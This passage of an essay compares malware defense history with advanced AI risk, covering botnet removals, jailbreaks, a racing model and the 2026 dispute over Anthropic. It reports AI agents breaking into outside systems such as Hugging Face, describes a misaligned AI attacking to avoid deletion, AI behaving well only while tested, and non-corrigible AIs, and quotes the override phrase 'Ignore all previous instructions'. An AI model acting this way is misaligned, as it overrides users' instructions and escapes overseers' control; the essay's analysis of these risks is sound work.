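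These operations avoided Welchia's worst problem because they didn't have to search for victims. The FBI could send commands to machines it already knew were infected, and the commands didn't spread. The operations also made one small change that investigators could test first, while Welchia tried to install a patch on computers its author had never seen. Court supervision helped too, because the FBI had to describe in advance what it would change and on which machines. But a judge's approval wouldn't have reduced Welchia's traffic, so the technical limits probably mattered at least as much as the legal ones.

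The authorized removals had weaknesses too. Even after a server's back door was removed, the server remained vulnerable until somebody patched it, and Microsoft saw criminals distributing Qakbot again within four months of the operation against it. The public knows about these operations mainly from the agencies that ran them, which have little reason to publicize failures. The operations were also slow. The FBI acted about six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the email server attacks, while Welchia's author responded to Blaster in a week.

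A testing program can also reach other people's computers by accident. The CERT Coordination Center warned in 1995 that SATAN's users could easily scan systems they hadn't meant to. In a more recent example, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). Anthropic also reported in 2026 that models had reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

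### Where defense fed offense

Witty is the clearest case of a defense that helped an attacker, because the worm could get in only through the security product. The zero-days in security appliances are similar, although an intruder who couldn't use one might have found another way in. Criminals used Cobalt Strike, a finished and professionally maintained product, in serious attacks. It almost certainly made some of those attacks easier, but nobody knows how many would have happened without it.

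SATAN is the best evidence that publishing a dangerous-looking tool need not lead to disaster. But attackers already had a similar program, and SATAN checked only for flaws that other people had published, so its release is little evidence of what happens when a tool gives attackers a new ability. The authorized removals don't appear to have helped attackers either. The CrowdStrike update and Welchia did cause damage, but without making any attacker more capable.

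The evidence isn't enough to tell whether the side effects of Metasploit, or of security products as a whole, outweigh the protection they provide. Researchers can count the servers attackers run and the zero-days attackers use, but they can't count the break-ins that the same tools prevented. An organization that fixed a weakness after a Metasploit test can't know whether anyone would have exploited it.

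Haste made some of these cases worse. CrowdStrike sent its file to everyone at once to avoid a short delay, and Welchia's author had at most a week to work out what the worm would do to real networks. Farmer and Venema released SATAN about two years after announcing it, which gave the response center time to examine a copy and tell administrators what to fix.

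## What carries over from malware to advanced AI

The history of malware defense is most relevant to early access, because Project Glasswing tried that proposal on the same kind of flaws that defenders have been patching for decades. It is less relevant to steering research toward protective uses, because firewalls and safer programming languages show only what such research can do for software, while its supporters also hope to stop pandemics. The history contains almost no precedent for racing to build the most powerful AI, because nobody tried to stop worms by being the first to write a more dangerous one.

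### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Malware defenders learned mostly from attacks that succeeded. Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall by default after Blaster, and disabled AutoRun after attackers had abused it for a decade. In the meantime, victims restored their files, replaced their machines or absorbed the loss. Even after NotPetya, Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days.

Many harms from AI, such as fraud and stolen data, would leave the same room for recovery. An engineered pandemic, or an AI system that people can no longer shut down, might not. Suppose each new generation of AI has a 5 percent chance of causing an irreversible disaster despite everyone's defenses. A scanner that worked 95 percent of the time would be a fine product, but the chance of getting through ten generations of AI would be only

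0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 percent.

This makes it more important to have defenses ready in advance, because nobody could wait for the first attack to learn what to build. But it also makes success less likely, because malware defenders rarely managed to do that. IBM, for example, foresaw fast-spreading viruses five years ahead and still missed the first two big outbreaks. The same problem counts against racing in particular, because a cautious developer's mistakes could be as permanent as a reckless one's.

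### Bodies and institutions

Mozilla controls Firefox's code and can repair most users' copies within days, but nobody can do the same for the human immune system. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators didn't authorize it until December. AI may shorten trials and manufacturing, but it probably helps most with design, which was already fast. Institutions can be slow to change too, as MGM learned when criminals tricked its help desk into giving them access.

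Defenders therefore need much longer outside software to turn a head start into protection (c in the earlier inequality). Six months of early access to a model that designs vaccines might protect hardly anyone. Protective research would have to start years before the threat, which is a reason to begin now with whatever takes longest to install.

Buterin recommends cleaning indoor air with filters and ultraviolet light, which is something like a firewall because it can work against airborne diseases that nobody has identified yet. Attackers are also at a disadvantage because they can't test how a pathogen spreads through a population without releasing it, whereas Scan4You's customers could test their malware in private until no scanner caught it.

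### What the attacker wants

Most malware authors want money, so defenders can often stop them by making attacks unprofitable. An attack that costs $50,000 and has a 1 percent chance of earning $1 million brings in only $10,000 on average, so a sensible criminal wouldn't attempt it.

A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, might attack even when it is likely to fail. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that a small chance of taking over is better than certain defeat for an AI that wants to keep existing and expects its developers to delete it. The essay quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that a model due for replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of success.

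Defenses that only raise the attacker's costs therefore carry over badly, while those that remove the opportunity to attack carry over better. For example, if a password works on only one machine, stealing it gives neither a thief nor an AI access to any other. Some malware attackers weren't after profit, such as spies and the Russian officers behind NotPetya, and defenders generally did worst against them.

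On the other hand, an AI that gambles early will often lose, and its failure would be a warning to everyone else. The essay adds that such an AI might also be overconfident, or want something much smaller than control of the world. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face was a warning of this kind. It led Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to worry in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Defenders got that lesson with little harm, but a warning helps only if people act on it. Fred Cohen's university responded to his 1983 virus experiments by banning further experiments.

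### When the defense could be the threat

A virus scanner has no goals. Security products have crashed computers and let intruders in, but only because of programming mistakes or because someone attacked them. Their makers could also assume that a product would behave the same for a customer as in a test under the same conditions.

Malware often behaves differently when it is being tested. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that look for signs of a simulated computer, such as an unusually small hard drive, and stay harmless if they find them. A capable AI could likewise behave well until it finds that it has an internet connection or can read today's news. A protective AI might then pass every test and still betray its owners after they had given it control of their networks.

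How much this problem matters depends on the defense. Rust's compiler and an ultraviolet lamp have no aims to conceal, so the problem hardly affects such research. Glasswing's model raised the problem, but it had a limited job, and people could check the flaws it reported before changing any software. An AI strong enough to stop dangerous AIs anywhere would need broad access and might have to act before anyone could check its decisions. Supporters of racing want to build that kind of system, so the problem is most serious for their plan.

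### Safety training and memory errors

Developers try to make language models safe partly by fine-tuning, which means training an already capable model on examples of how to answer dangerous requests. People then look for jailbreaks, prompts that get around this training. Williams-King and colleagues compare this contest to the decades programmers have spent patching memory errors.

Memory errors can let attackers pass off data as instructions. Language models have a similar weakness because they read the developer's instructions and the user's text as one string, with no strict boundary between them. For 22 months, until July 2024, users could get OpenAI's leading models to abandon a developer's instructions by writing "Ignore all previous instructions". Translating a forbidden request into another language sometimes worked too. Jailbreaks are easy enough to create that bloggers keep lists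 of working ones, while defenses take effort and often fail against the next method. The paper predicts that attackers will keep winning until developers find more principled designs, as programmers did with memory-safe languages.

The comparison describes well how attackers adapt, but it understates what patching can achieve. The paper finds little success in decades of work on securing C and C++. Yet Microsoft's built-in protections helped make mass attacks rarer even though most of the underlying code remained, though they didn't stop determined spies. Safety training could similarly make casual misuse of AI rarer.

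A company that runs a model on its own servers can also watch people try new jailbreaks and change the model for every user at once, which most sellers of C programs can't do. It loses this advantage when it releases the model's weights, because it can't recall the copies and anyone can try to train the refusals out of them.

The paper may be too hopeful about its proposed solution. Rust can stop a program from reading past the end of a list because that error has an exact definition, which the compiler or the running program can check. "Helping someone do harm" has no such definition, and the same question about a software flaw can come from its maintainer or from a thief. Williams-King and colleagues want developers of potentially catastrophic systems to use formal methods, which give mathematical guarantees about what a system will do. Their example is NASA, which spends about $30 million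 a year, or $75 a line, to keep a 400,000-line program to 0.01 bugs per 1,000 lines. That is four bugs in the whole program, compared with 6,000 to 20,000 at the paper's figure for average professional code. But NASA's engineers could write down what their program was supposed to do, and nobody can yet do that for a general-purpose AI.

### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models mathematically how a race could make AI more dangerous.

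In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

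Suppose µ is 2, enmity is 1, and there are two teams, Alpha with a capability of 1.5 and Beta with 1.2. Each knows the other's capability. If Alpha chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 1.0. Beta could beat that by choosing 0.19, for a score of 1.01. Beta's AI would then have only a 19 percent chance of success, but Beta would still choose 0.19 because it gets nothing if Alpha wins.

Alpha therefore has to cut its own safety until Beta can't gain by undercutting it. That happens at

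s = Δ / e,

where Δ is Alpha's lead in capability, here 0.3. Alpha's score is now 1.2, which Beta could match only by taking no precautions at all. So Alpha wins, as it would have if both teams had been careful, but with a 70 percent chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, Alpha could choose a safety level of 0.6, and the risk would fall to 40 percent.

Now suppose each team knows only its own capability, x. Both then choose

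s = x / (en − e + 1),

which is x / 2 in this example. Alpha chooses 0.75 and Beta 0.6. Alpha still wins, but the risk is only 25 percent, because Alpha doesn't know how close Beta is.

If the teams don't know even their own capabilities, both choose complete safety. Lowering its safety level, s, by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by 0.005, but it would also add 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which cancels the gain.

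Averaged over all possible capabilities, with µ at 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams raise the risk because each is less likely to win. With five teams that know nothing, cutting corners improves a team's chance of winning as much as before, but the added danger matters to the team only in the one-fifth of cases where it would have won anyway. Each team therefore lowers its safety to 0.4.

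Both patterns have exceptions. When skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and a weak team rarely wins against a large field. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

The model gives some support to racing, because the leader can take more precautions as its lead grows. With a lead of 1, Alpha could take every precaution. But a cautious developer that joins a race also adds a team, and going from two teams to three raises the risk from 42 to 53 percent when everyone's capability is public. The model can't show whether an unusually careful newcomer would offset that increase, since all its teams have the same motives.

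Real developers may also become more secretive as they race, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts. Secrecy lowers the risk in the example above, but outside the model it makes public debate about the dangers harder. Armstrong and colleagues concede that it can also hinder the trust rivals need to reach an agreement.

People don't necessarily behave like the model's teams, so *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put pairs of participants in a simplified race. They repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more immediately but built up a risk. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The experiment and an accompanying model suggest that unsafe choices can come from early momentum, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind, as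 well as a taste for risk. But each player's risk affected only that player, so the experiment doesn't cover the possibility that one team's disaster harms everyone.

Supporters of racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject that description in *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks). They think that supporters may overestimate the prize and that racing makes rivals more likely to race too. The best answer to the second claim is Karnofsky's point that many rivals race because they want to. If he's right, one company's restraint changes little, but a company that holds back loses less influence if its rivals slow down too.

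### Could well-behaved AIs defend the world?

In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Karnofsky argues that AIs no smarter than people could still defeat humanity if they outnumbered us, controlled more resources and worked together. The same reasoning offers some hope for defense, because defenders will have the numbers and the resources if most AIs do what people want. In a 2022 essay, Karnofsky proposed "defensive deployment", in which cautious developers quickly put safe systems to work to prevent problems from systems that less cautious developers build.

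Buterin made a related argument in July 2025, in response to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligent AI wipes out humanity with biological weapons. He objected that the leading AI in the scenario becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defenses barely improve. He argued that if the strongest AI could cover the countryside with factories within a few years, somewhat weaker AIs could at least equip buildings with air filters and sensors.

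The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes doubts that good AIs would be enough. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, gives several reasons they might fail:

- Attack may be much easier than defense.
- People may not trust the good AIs enough to let them act.
- The good AIs may lack resources.
- They may have to prevent dangerous AIs from being built at all, because stopping them later is too hard.

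Byrnes doesn't expect better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society to solve these problems. The remaining options he considers are extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, building a massive defense system, or relying on friendly AIs that are "non-corrigible" (people can't correct them or switch them off).

The history of malware defense partly supports Byrnes's point about trust. The FBI, which needed a court's permission, acted much more slowly than Welchia's author, who didn't ask for any, and many companies don't let even their own security staff shut down a machine. The history gives less reason for pessimism about the balance between attack and defense, because the firewall and Rust made some attacks much harder and need little upkeep. Numbers and resources are an uncertain advantage, since in Ross Anderson's example Brian's far greater resources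 hardly helped him when the software had many flaws.

The biggest difference between malware and advanced AI is how many failures defenders can tolerate. Society survived thousands of malware outbreaks, whereas Byrnes is worried about a single AI getting through once. That makes his extreme options easier to understand, but malware defenders relied most on being able to fix their mistakes, and an AI that nobody can correct would take that ability away.

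### The dispute over Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to the statement, Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI, which does the work of building better AI, could escape human control, yet the company is racing "to build it first". The statement also accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges and using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public.

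The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the Center's announcement made the more specific charges that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its commitments to a unilateral pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

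The objection concerns the side-effects premise as it applies to racing, because a company that races may bring on the danger it says it wants to prevent. It does not extend to giving defenders better tools.

A spokesperson defended Anthropic to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, by saying that it has tried to create a "race to the top" on safety. The company hopes that building AI carefully and still succeeding commercially will make its rivals compete on safety. The same month, Amodei (2026) explained the idea at length in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and denied that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He also thinks AI will be among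 the best tools for defending against other AI that people misuse or build carelessly.

Amodei concedes that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds everyone up. He opposes stopping development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But since September he has argued that companies should slow down, and that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. In November he proposed laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

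This defense depends more on rivals copying good practices than on being first. Software companies have sometimes copied each other's good practices. Firefox began installing updates silently in 2012, several years after Chrome. But silent updates were also convenient for users and didn't make Mozilla slower than Google. In the racing model, the hard choice is whether to adopt precautions that would make a team lose its lead, and the recent evidence on that is less encouraging. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a wider retreat in July. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warns of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which then encourages companies to loosen them further.

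Nate Soares, who signed the statement and heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is unsure whether it can be moral to build dangerous technology more safely than one's competitors. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argues that a company that takes on this responsibility must also do everything it can to change the circumstances that seem to force it to race. Amodei's proposals are an attempt to do that, but most of them need rivals or governments to cooperate. Anthropic did commit on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but its critics want a stronger promise, to pause even if nobody else does.
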